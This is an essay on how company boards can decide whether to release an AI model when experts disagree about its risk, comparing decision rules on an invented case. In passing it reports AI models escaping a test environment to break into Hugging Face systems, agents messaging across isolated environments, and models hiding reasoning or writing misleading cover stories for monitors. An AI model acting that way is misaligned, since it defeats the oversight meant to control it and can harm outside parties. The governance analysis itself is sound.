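# Decision Rules for Boards When Experts Disagree About Whether an AI Model Is Dangerous

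## The decision a board faces when its experts disagree

Companies that build large AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities before they release it. They check, for example, whether the model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether it does things nobody authorised. Specialists can interpret the same results very differently. The company's managers usually decide what to do next, but in some companies the board of directors or one of its committees can overrule them. Its members may then have to decide while qualified people still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

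A default rule is what the board does if its experts still disagree. The board might side with the more worried experts, average the experts' estimates, require whoever wants the release to prove the model is safe, or wait. Whichever rule it uses, the board will sometimes make a mistake, either by holding back a model that was safe enough (a false alarm) or by releasing one that was not (a miss). The choice between rules depends largely on which of these mistakes the board would rather make, and how often.

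Board members rarely see raw test results. They get a briefing that typically covers what the testers found, what safeguards management proposes and what it recommends. The briefing may include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Who writes the briefing strongly affects how much of the experts' disagreement the board sees.

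### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has a committee of this kind with a fairly long public record. It began in May 2024 as an advisory body to the full board, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, among its leaders (OpenAI, 2024). Four months later the company turned it into an independent oversight committee without Altman. The new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced that Paul Christiano would join them. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works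 on keeping AI in line with human interests, and had advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). Two of these five people, Kolter and Christiano, are AI researchers.

OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with the safety concerns. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened that power. They allowed OpenAI to convert its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) on terms that included oversight by Kolter's committee. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that the panel could halt the release of systems it found unsafe. Kolter said more mildly that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain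 mitigations are met". Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the conversion, interprets the agreements as giving the committee something close to a right of approval, including the power to stop a release. It also notes that OpenAI has published neither the contract language nor its own view of what counts as a safety and security decision, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how far the power extends. Kolter has testified that the committee has formally requested delays twice.

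The committee depends on the company for most of what it knows. Company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations of major releases, and OpenAI promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams. Kolter may attend the for-profit board's meetings and see what that board learns about safety decisions. But the committee's members all serve part time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. If the committee hears about a dispute among the technical staff, it will therefore probably hear management's version.

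In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. In May, a team at OpenAI had noticed AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) exchanging messages across test environments that should have been separate, but did not grasp what this meant. On June 27, responding staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain, which retells these events, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

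Board members can look for information that does not pass through management. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the partners but held that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the promise. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Even with those limits, the reports would give a board something to check management's briefings against.

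After OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote directly to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warning that the firings and the way the company had communicated them had left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denies that the researchers' safety concerns had anything to do with the dismissals, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, a Greek article that relays CNBC. Whichever account is right, dissent reaches a board late if it comes only from people who have already lost their jobs.

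### Hold, limited release and full release

A board that sees only a choice between full release and no release (a hold) has usually overlooked limited release, in which the company gives the model to a few users or removes some of its capabilities.

Developers have both restricted releases and delayed them. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave its Mythos model only to a small group because of its hacking capabilities, although Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cites a company representative as saying that Anthropic had never formally planned to make that version generally available. OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model but at first reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Beaumont's *OpenAI delays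 new AI model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised security concerns.

When a board votes to hold a model, it decides only whether customers can use it. Employees and automated systems inside the company may go on using it every day. Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that it was using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding and other internal work and had no current plans to release it. This was not an emergency measure, as the company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Unreleased models can still do harm, as those behind the Hugging Face attack did.

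### The staff dispute of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, the news site Axios published the fullest public account so far of experts disagreeing over whether models are fit for release. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, but others disagreed and wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One idea was to let outsiders benefit through narrower products for enterprise work,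 science and mathematics, which would amount to a limited release.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for a recent model in order to improve security.

Business Standard and Business Today both took the story from Axios, so the three articles amount to one piece of evidence. The sources are unnamed, and the story refers to "many employees" without giving a number. A board could do little with the two positions, "fixable" and "not fixable", as stated, because neither gives the probability of a specific outcome. It would first need to find out what the two camps disagree about.

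### Evidence, mechanisms and values

Experts may disagree about the evidence itself, because one team has seen logs that another has not or because they differ over what a test measured. For instance, Mills's sources say that the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. How often a particular model does this is a factual question that more testing can narrow down, although testing is harder if the model recognises that it is being tested.

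Other disputes are about how a model would come to cause harm. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many of today's safety methods would then stop working. Someone who believes this will find little comfort in clean test results, since a model able to trick its testers would produce them too. A colleague who expects failures to show up early, while engineers can still fix them, will take the same results as good news, though neither has misread the data.

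Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, argued that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up the development of their own successors, and that this creates a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He was uncertain about the timing and wrote that full automation of AI research might take several months or several years. A pre-release test of one model cannot settle this question, which also concerns more than that model. Boards can easily confuse estimates of such a broad risk with estimates for a single model. A lab researcher quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) put the risk above 10% within the next decade. A colleague could give 0.1% for a single model over a single year without contradicting him. Some disputes will disappear once all the experts estimate the same harm, over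 the same period, under the same release plan, so a board should have them do this before it concludes that they disagree.

Experts may also differ in their values, in which case they could agree on every probability and still recommend different things. In November 2026 Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, criticised Anthropic as too willing to let AI systems take over decisions that belong to people. Business Standard reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the charge "absurd" and said his critics had confused whether AI should govern human affairs with whether it should do particular tasks with more autonomy. Part of that quarrel was plainly about who believed what, but it also involved a question that a better estimate of the risk would not answer, which is how much human control people should give up for faster drug discovery or safer driving.

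To sort these cases, a board can first ask each expert what they would recommend if the other side's probability were correct. If the experts swap recommendations, they disagree about probability; if they keep their original advice, they disagree about values. When the dispute is about probability, the board can then ask what result would change each expert's mind and how soon someone could produce it. Experts who can name a feasible test probably disagree about evidence. If they can't, they more likely disagree about the mechanism.

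### When a dispute counts as unresolved

A dispute is unresolved if it remains after the experts have shared their evidence and nobody can settle it before the board must decide. If one team holds logs that another has never seen, the board should ask them to compare evidence and does not need a default rule yet. The same applies if staff are too frightened to say what they know, as the three dismissed researchers feared their colleagues had become, because their silence in the briefing would look like agreement.

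The other condition depends on a deadline, and whoever sets the deadline has some power over the outcome. Managers who schedule a launch for Friday can make almost any dispute impossible to settle in time. A board should therefore ask why it must decide by then, and whether waiting would cause any harm.

A board has to treat disputes about values separately. No test can settle them, so waiting won't help, and a rule for handling expert disagreement isn't suited to them either. A specialist in network security, for example, has no special authority on how many cured patients would justify a given chance of disaster. The board has to answer that question itself and then check whether its experts still disagree about the probabilities. Most of the remaining disputes will be about mechanism, and some will be about evidence where the decisive test takes longer than the board has.

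### Expected value, with known and unknown odds

The standard way to compare risky options is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding the products. A free ticket with a 10% chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5. No single ticket pays $5, which is the average over a great many tickets. This is a reason for some care in using expected value when a board will make a particular decision only once.

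The calculation also needs a starting probability. If someone will draw one ball from a jar of 1,000, and people have counted 50 black balls in it, the chance of drawing black is known to be 5%. If nobody may look inside, one group of careful people might conclude from indirect clues that the jar contains one black ball, while another concludes that it contains 50. The jar still holds a definite number of black balls, but the two groups share no method for working out which of them is more likely to be right. Economists often call the first situation risk and the second uncertainty, a distinction that Frank Knight drew in 1921.

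A new AI model is much more like the closed jar. Nobody has released it before, so there is no record of past releases showing how often harm follows. The board can still assign a probability, w, to the more worried group being right, and then do the arithmetic as before. But w is a judgement about people and arguments, and multiplying it by other numbers does not make it more reliable.

### The running case

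The following case and its numbers are invented. A company wants to release a new model, and its board is considering outcomes over the next 12 months. Full release would bring a benefit of $1bn, but severe harm, if it happened, would cost $100bn. The experts have shared their evidence and still disagree. The lower-risk group puts the probability of severe harm under full release at 0.1%, and the higher-risk group at 5%. Limited release would bring 30% of the benefit with one-tenth the probability of severe harm, though the harm would be just as large if it happened. Holding the model back is worth zero.

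If p is the probability of harm under full release, the expected values in billions of dollars are:

- full release: 1 − 100p
- limited release: 0.3 − 10p
- hold: 0

The formulas count the benefit in full even if harm occurs, which simplifies the arithmetic and changes the results little. With p at 0.1%, full release is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and limited release is worth 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29. With p at 5%, full release is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and limited release is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

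| Option | Expected value if the lower-risk group is right ($bn) | Expected value if the higher-risk group is right ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.9 | −4 |
| Limited release | 0.29 | −0.2 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

The board should release the model to everyone if the lower-risk group is right, and should not release it at all if the higher-risk group is right. Limited release is not the best option in either case.

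Limited release is the best option when p is between about 0.78% and 3%. Full release is best below that range, and hold is best above it. The lower cut-off is where full release and limited release are worth the same (1 − 100p = 0.3 − 10p), and the upper one is where limited release and hold are worth the same. A board can use these cut-offs to work out which disagreements it doesn't need to resolve. The best option differs between the two groups' estimates of 0.1% and 5%, so the board needs a default rule. Had the groups said 0.9% and 2%, they would still have disagreed by a factor of more than two, but limited release would have been best on either estimate and the board would not have needed a default rule.

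### What a single money scale leaves out

Putting everything in dollars makes the options comparable, but it leaves out a lot, including who would gain or lose the money. The company and its customers would collect most of the $1bn, while the $100bn loss could fall on people who never used the model or agreed to the risk. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general allow its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions and require them to disregard stockholders' financial interests. A board bound by such a term could count a model's benefits to the public, but not the profit from selling it.

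Averaging also hides how bad the worst result is. Under full release, the company ends the year at either +1 or −99, never at 0.9 or −4. A 1% chance of losing $100bn has the same expected value as a certain loss of $1bn, but most people would not treat them as equal, particularly if nobody could recover from the larger loss. The 12-month window leaves out any later harm. The zero for hold assumes that a model kept inside the company does no damage there, which Anthropic's own spokesperson would dispute.

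Some losses, such as deaths or a loss of human control over important decisions, have no market price. Someone still has to write a figure in the harm column, and that figure involves a value judgement even though it looks like a technical input. Suppose a director in the invented case thinks $100bn is far too low for the harm and writes $1,000bn instead. Even on the lower-risk group's own estimate of 0.1%, full release is then worth zero and limited release is worth 0.2, so that group would have to recommend limited release without having changed its view of the model.

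## Rules for choosing between rival risk estimates

Once the board has settled on $100bn as the cost of severe harm, it still has two estimates of how likely that harm is. The best decision is full release under one estimate and hold under the other. To average the two, the board needs a probability that each group is right. Decision theorists have also devised rules that don't need this probability, which are attractive to a board that has no idea how to set it.

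### Weighted averaging

*A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) gives the standard averaging formula, for a decision maker who thinks it inappropriate to add a view of his own and relies on experts instead. Every expert gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The decision maker multiplies each estimate by its weight and adds the results. In the running case the higher-risk group gets weight w and the lower-risk group gets the rest:

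pooled probability = (1 − w) × 0.1% + w × 5%

Applying the same weights to the payoff table gives these expected values, in billions of dollars:

- full release: 0.9 − 4.9w
- limited release: 0.29 − 0.49w
- hold: 0

Full release is best if w is below 13.8%, limited release is best from there to 59.2%, and hold is best above that. To justify full release, a board therefore has to be more than 86% confident that the lower-risk group is right. The threshold is this high because full release gains only 0.61 more than limited release if that group is right, but loses 3.8 more if it is wrong.

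The directors do not have to agree on an exact figure for w if their estimates lead to the same decision. For example, if one director estimates 20% and another 50%, both figures lead to limited release.

The number w is not the share of experts in the higher-risk group, because nine people who learned the same theory from the same teacher may all make the same mistake. In some fields, analysts can weight experts by how well their past predictions turned out, but nobody has a track record of predicting severe harm from AI models.

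A board that gives the groups equal weight because there seems to be no reason to favour either is still choosing a value for w. With w at 50%, limited release is worth only $45m more than hold, and if severe harm would cost $120bn instead of $100bn, the board should hold.

### How the pooling method can decide the outcome

A board that gives two probabilities equal weight can still average them in more than one way. The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 5% is 2.55%, which favours limited release. The main alternative, logarithmic or geometric pooling, uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives about 1 to 138, which is a probability of about 0.72%. This is below the 0.78% cut-off, so the board should release the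 model to everyone.

So the same two estimates with the same equal weights lead to different decisions. The geometric result is much lower because it is the midpoint in ratios. The higher estimate is 50 times the lower one, and 0.72% is about seven times the lower estimate and a seventh of the higher one.

There are respectable arguments for geometric pooling. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as averaging the experts' evidence. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), it gives more weight to an expert's low probability than ordinary averaging does. In its example, two experts give one of three possible outcomes probabilities of 36% and 5%. The ordinary average is 20.5%, but geometric pooling gives 15%. The same work reports that geometric pooling typically does better on real data, although ordinary averaging often beats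 more sophisticated methods.

A manager who wanted the release could cite all of this. The board therefore needs a reason for choosing a method that is independent of the resulting decision. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) offer one. They asked how a pair of estimates would have to arise for each method to give exactly the right answer, and checked the results by simulation.

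Ordinary averaging is exact when one of several cases applies and nobody knows which. For example, a claim about "Cambridge" might have a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. Geometric pooling is exact in less common situations. It is exact when two experts with independent evidence exaggerate in the same way, each reporting odds of 16 to 1 when their own evidence justifies 4 to 1. It is also exact when both experts report the same evidence correctly, but then their estimates are identical and don't need pooling.

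A dispute about mechanism closely resembles the Cambridge example. Either the model can trick its testers or it can't, and each group's estimate may be sensible if its theory is right. Ordinary averaging is then the correct method, with w as the probability that the higher-risk theory is true. But Tammet and colleagues assume the origin of the estimates is known, so the board still has to decide which kind of dispute it has.

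When two experts hold independent evidence about the same case and started from the same probability, a board can combine their estimates by multiplying their odds and dividing by the starting odds. This method should rarely apply to an unresolved dispute, because the experts have already shared their evidence, but it shows how much the combined answer can depend on the starting probability, which the final estimates leave out. Suppose one group estimates the risk at 0.1% and another at 5%. If both started at 0.1%, the first group's evidence changed nothing and the combined answer is 5%. If both started at 5%, the combined answer is 0.1%. If both started at 0.01%, each group independently found reasons to worry, and the combined answer is 34.5%, far above either estimate.

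The good record of geometric pooling may not carry over to rare disasters either. Studies of forecasting tournaments found that scores improved further when researchers pushed the pooled estimate away from 50%. That may be a reasonable starting point for a yes-or-no question about next year's politics, but it isn't for severe harm from a single model, and pushing away from it can produce silly results. Multiplying the logarithm of the pooled odds by 1.5 would turn 0.72% into about 0.06%, which is below either group's estimate.

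Choosing the wrong method would matter less if the board's cut-offs were near 50%. Tammet and colleagues proved that ordinary averaging, geometric pooling and straight multiplication of the odds give results on the same side of 50%. With other cut-offs, they can lead to different decisions. In a simulation of experts with independent evidence, averaging led to no greater loss than the correct method when the cut-off for action was 50%. When the cut-off was 20%, the loss per decision was 0.182 with averaging and 0.165 with the correct method, on a scale where missing a fault counts as a loss of 1. The board's cut-offs of 0.78% and 3% are much further from 50%.

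### The worst-case rule

A board that doesn't trust any value of w can choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed this rule, called maximin or minimax, in 1950.

The rule is almost useless here if the board applies it directly to possible outcomes. The worst result is −99 under full release, −99.7 under limited release (the harm is as large and the benefit smaller) and 0 under hold. The board would hold even if everyone agreed that the chance of harm was one in a billion. It would also rank limited release below full release, although limited release is ten times less likely to cause the harm.

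In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule a more usable form, known as maxmin expected utility. The decision maker starts with a set of probabilities instead of a single one, works out each option's expected value under every probability in the set, and keeps the lowest:

value of an option = its lowest expected value over all the probabilities in the set

The best option is the one whose lowest value is highest. In the running case, the lowest values are −4 for full release, −0.2 for limited release and 0 for holding, so the board should hold.

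Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's choices. The most distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. They proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if applying the rule to some set of probabilities. Their proof does not establish which experts' estimates a board should include in that set.

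That gap matters because, in the running case, both kinds of release become less valuable as the probability of harm rises, so the lowest expected value always comes from the highest estimate the board has admitted. If 40 experts say 0.1% and one says 5%, the board holds the release, and would still hold it if the 40 halved their estimates. An expert who wants to stop a release only has to report a number above 3%. Some defenders of precaution, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, think that following the most pessimistic view is justified when the worst outcome is intolerable. But doing so has a serious drawback if anyone can join the set by naming a large number.

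The usual reply is to limit which estimates count. The board could require every expert to describe how the harm would come about and to answer questions from someone in the other group. It could also check each estimate against past experience. Suppose an expert puts the annual risk at 20% and believes that earlier models were just as dangerous. If 40 of those models had each been on the market for a year without causing severe harm, the chance of that record under the expert's estimate would be about 1 in 7,500. Under an estimate of 5%, the chance would be 13%, which is too high to rule the estimate out.

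These tests would keep out careless or strategic estimates, but they also make admission the most important decision. The board holds if the 5% estimate is in the set, but releases the model to everyone if only the 0.1% estimate remains. Under averaging, directors who doubt the higher-risk group can lower w a little. Under the worst-case rule, they can only admit the group's estimate and let it determine the decision, or exclude it and give it no influence.

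The rule's recommendation can also depend on gains or losses that the board's choice doesn't affect. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) list a condition called bonus invariance, under which a gain or loss that is the same for every option should not change the decision. Suppose that if models like this one are safe, competitors will release theirs too, and the company will lose $5bn of business whatever its own board decides. The values if the lower-risk group is right then fall to −4.1 for full release, −4.71 for limited release and −5 for hold. The worst result is now −5 for hold and −4.1 for full release, so the rule switches from hold to full release, even though the model is exactly as dangerous as before.

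### Hurwicz's mix of best and worst case

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a less gloomy rule. The decision maker chooses a number α between 0 and 1 to express how optimistic to be, and scores each option as follows:

score = α × best case + (1 − α) × worst case

When α is 0, this is the worst-case rule. In the running case, the best and worst cases are the expected values under each group's estimate. The board should then hold if α is below 40.8%, choose limited release if α is between 40.8% and 86.2%, and choose full release if α is above 86.2%.

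These thresholds are the averaging thresholds subtracted from 100%. With only two estimates, both kinds of release do best if the lower-risk group is right and worst if the higher-risk group is right, so α is equivalent to 1 − w. A director who chooses α by temperament therefore acts as though the lower-risk group had probability α of being right.

With more estimates, the two rules can recommend different choices. If one of ten experts puts the risk at 0.1%, one at 5% and the other eight at 0.3%, the ordinary average is 0.75%, which favours full release. If those eight said 4% instead, the average would be 3.71% and the board should hold. Under Hurwicz's rule with α at one half, the board should choose limited release in both cases, because the rule uses only the lowest and highest estimates.

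Hurwicz knew that his rule ignored every outcome between the best and worst cases, and he defended this with an argument. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reconstructs a theorem that he later refined with Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a person ranks options consistently and never ranks an option below one that is no better in any possible state of the world. Suppose also that the ranking does not depend on which state brings which payoff, and does not change when a state is split into two with the same payoffs. The theorem shows that this person must be indifferent between any two options with the same best and worst cases.

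Each condition seems harmless if the decision maker knows nothing about how likely the states are. The post's author likes Hurwicz's approach but finds its focus on extremes too restrictive. One reader suggested treating the theorem as an impossibility result, since someone who refuses to assign any probabilities has no principled way to weight the cases in the middle. This seems to me the better reading for a board, because its experts have given it probabilities and it is therefore not as ignorant as the conditions assume.

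### Minimax regret

In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing options by regret, the gap between what an option delivers and what the best option would have delivered in the same circumstances. The decision maker finds each option's largest possible regret and chooses the option where that figure is smallest.

In the running case the best option is worth 0.9 if the lower-risk group is right and 0 if the higher-risk group is right. Subtracting each option's value from these gives its regrets:

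| Option | Regret if the lower-risk group is right ($bn) | Regret if the higher-risk group is right ($bn) | Largest regret ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Limited release | 0.61 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| Hold | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Under minimax regret, the board should choose limited release, which is never very far from the best option. Unlike the worst-case rule, minimax regret counts the benefit a board gives up by holding back a safe model, so it penalizes false alarms as well as misses. The choice is also fairly stable, since severe harm would have to cost more than about $217bn before the rule switched to holding the model back, compared with about $118bn for averaging with equal weights.

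That stability has a downside, because the rule doesn't use w. A board that was 95% sure the higher-risk group was right would still choose limited release, with an expected loss of about $176m.

Minimax regret also depends on which options are on the list. TU Delft's slides include a condition called row adjunction, under which a new option may be chosen but must not change the choice among the old ones. Minimax regret violates this condition. Suppose management adds the option of publishing the whole model for anyone to copy and modify, worth 4.5 if the lower-risk group is right and −20 if the higher-risk group is right. Its largest regret is 20, so nobody would choose it. But adding it raises the regret of every other option if the lower-risk group is right. The largest regret rises to 4.21 for limited release and 4.5 for hold, but stays at 4 for full release. Under minimax regret, the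 board should now choose full release, only because management added a more reckless option.

One can defend this because regret does depend on what a person could have done. It is still an awkward rule for boards, since managers usually draw up the list of options. Removing options that the board would never approve helps, although directors may disagree about which ones those are.

### Known odds and disputed odds

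Averaging avoids both problems. Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others, and a loss that the board cannot avoid lowers every option's score equally. The common complaint is that the average hides how much the experts disagree. A pooled estimate of 2.55% could come from experts who say 0.1% and 5%, or from experts who say 2.5% and 2.6%. The decision is limited release in both cases, and a director who saw only the average could not tell which case applied.

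Reporting the separate estimates next to the average is part of the remedy. It is harder to say whether the board should decide differently when the odds are in dispute. Daniel Ellsberg devised the standard test of this question. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person chooses which urn to draw from and wins $100 for drawing a ball of a named colour.

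Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the known urn whether the winning colour was red or black. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn for red must think red is less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that such choices are deliberate and orderly, and that many reasonable people do not wish to follow Savage's theory in these situations. He had tried his examples on some leading theorists, and Savage himself violated the theory, though Paul Samuelson did not. A minority of people preferred the unknown urn, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable.

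Directors can similarly ask themselves whether they would treat an agreed risk of 2.55% the same way as an even split between estimates of 0.1% and 5%. If they average the estimates, they choose limited release in both cases. Under the worst-case rule, they still choose limited release when experts agree on 2.55%, but hold the model back when experts are split.

Ellsberg suggested a compromise in which decision makers shift their best estimate towards the worst case, and shift it further the less confident they are in it. In the running case, this means raising w. A board that puts w at 10% but has only 90% confidence in that figure would act as if w were 19%, and would choose limited release instead of full release.

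### Smooth ambiguity models

Economists use "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the odds themselves. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, found a way to count it against an option without handing control to the highest estimate. The decision maker works out the option's expected value under each possible probability, as before, but then passes these values through a function, φ, before averaging them. With two groups:

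score = (1 − w) × φ(value if the lower-risk group is right) + w × φ(value if the higher-risk group is right)

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary averaging. If φ bends so that bad values count for more than good ones, the rule favors options less when the groups disagree sharply about them.

One convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−θx), where x is in billions of dollars and a larger θ means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. It is easier to follow as a penalty, e^(−θx), which the board tries to minimise. With θ at 0.5 and w at 10%, full release has a penalty of 0.64 if the lower-risk group is right and 7.39 if the higher-risk group is right, for a weighted average of 1.31. The average for limited release is 0.89, and the penalty for hold is always 1. This rule therefore favours limited release, whereas ordinary averaging with the same w favours full release.

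| θ | Full release is best if w is below | Hold is best if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary averaging) | 13.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 56.2% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 53.2% |
| 5 | almost 0 | 30.8% |

A moderate dislike of ambiguity mostly rules out full release. It has much less effect on the choice between limited release and hold, because the two groups' values for limited release are only 0.49 apart. As θ grows, hold becomes the preferred option over more of the range. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin expected utility as the limiting case of their model, in which aversion to ambiguity is infinite.

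The model also separates what decision makers believe from how much they dislike ambiguity. A board could take its experts' advice on w and set θ itself as a matter of policy, much as it would set the value of a life saved.

No director knows their own θ. It may be easier to ask directors what level of risk, if the experts all agreed on it, would make full release as unattractive as it is when the experts are evenly split between 0.1% and 5%. A director who answers 2.55% has no aversion to ambiguity, and an answer of about 3.8% corresponds to a θ of 0.5.

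A board's w may also be harder to determine than the formula implies. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) derives this kind of model from conditions on choices and studies the special case in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probability. A single release, whether or not it causes harm, reveals very little about whether the probability was 0.1% or 5%.

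### Is it rational to avoid unknown odds?

These models assume that Ellsberg's choices are reasonable. *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) argues that they are not, because theorists who accept them as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as taking sunk costs into account or avoiding information.

An invented example shows why a board could avoid information. Suppose all the experts put the risk at 0.7%, so the board plans a full release worth 0.3. Someone then offers a free test that is equally likely to give a clean or a bad result. According to one theory, a clean result means the risk is 0.1% and a bad one means it is 1.3%. The rival theory reverses these figures, because a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well, while a model that fails openly is not hiding anything.

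Whatever the result, the risk is now 1.3% under one of the theories. A board that follows the worst-case rule will therefore switch to limited release, which is worth only 0.23 by the estimate everyone shared before the test. The board can foresee this, so it does better by refusing the test. A board that gives the theories equal weight still estimates the risk at 0.7% after either result, so it has no reason to refuse.

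Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the worst-case rule behaves consistently over time if the set of probabilities has a particular structure and the decision maker fixes in advance what information will arrive and when. A board could fix its schedule of tests, but would have trouble keeping to it because new incidents and evidence turn up without warning.

The critique appeared in a 2009 special issue of Economics and Philosophy, alongside responses from several defenders of ambiguity models, including Gilboa and Schmeidler. Nehring, another contributor, worried that theorists who treat ambiguity as a matter of taste tend to lose sight of the ambiguity itself and see only people's aversion to it. This warning is useful for boards because thin evidence is a fact about the model and its tests, which directors can discuss separately from their own nervousness about it.

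In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein also conceded that the standard theory, in which people assign probabilities and update them, does not explain what makes a belief reasonable in the first place. A board can use the theory to decide what to do once it has a value for w, but not to judge whether 10% or 40% is the sensible value. The critique is therefore a stronger argument against the worst-case rule than for any particular average.

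Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offered an explanation of Ellsberg's choices that applies fairly well to boards. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet on unknown odds may have rigged them, so people learn to stay away. They think people misapply this habit in experiments, where nobody has rigged anything. A board briefed by managers who want to launch is closer to ordinary life than to the experiment, but it does not need a special rule to act on its suspicion. If the directors think management has left out evidence for the higher risk estimate, they should raise w, and going from 10% to 20% is enough to turn a full release into a limited one.

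## Burden and standard of proof for releasing a model

Directors who can't agree on w, the probability that the higher-risk group is right, may still agree on which side has the burden of proof. A judge who remains unsure what happened must still decide the case, and the law fixes in advance which side then loses. A board can likewise decide in advance whether to release a model if its directors remain unsure.

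A board has to decide who must produce the evidence, which side loses if the evidence is insufficient, and how strong the evidence must be. The second decision assigns the burden of proof, and the third sets the standard of proof.

### Who produces the evidence and who loses without it

The burden of proof falls on the side that loses if the evidence is inconclusive, which may not be the side that has to produce the evidence. Suppose a board requires management to run every test the experts can think of, then releases the model unless a test shows it to be dangerous. Management produces the evidence, but the people who object to the release bear the burden of proof, because inconclusive results lead to release.

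Management is the obvious party to produce the evidence because it has the model, the test logs and the staff. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about regulators, who know much less about a model than its developer does. Giving management the burden of proof also means that missing evidence counts against release, so a manager who wants to launch has a reason to run awkward tests that they would otherwise gain by skipping.

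Developers already carry this burden in high-risk industries with mature risk management, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024). Designers of nuclear reactors, for example, must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. The paper proposes similar limits for AI, with an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons. If the running case had such a limit, the board would have to hold the model whichever group was right and however large the benefit, because even the lower-risk estimate is 100 times the limit.

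### The Challenger launch

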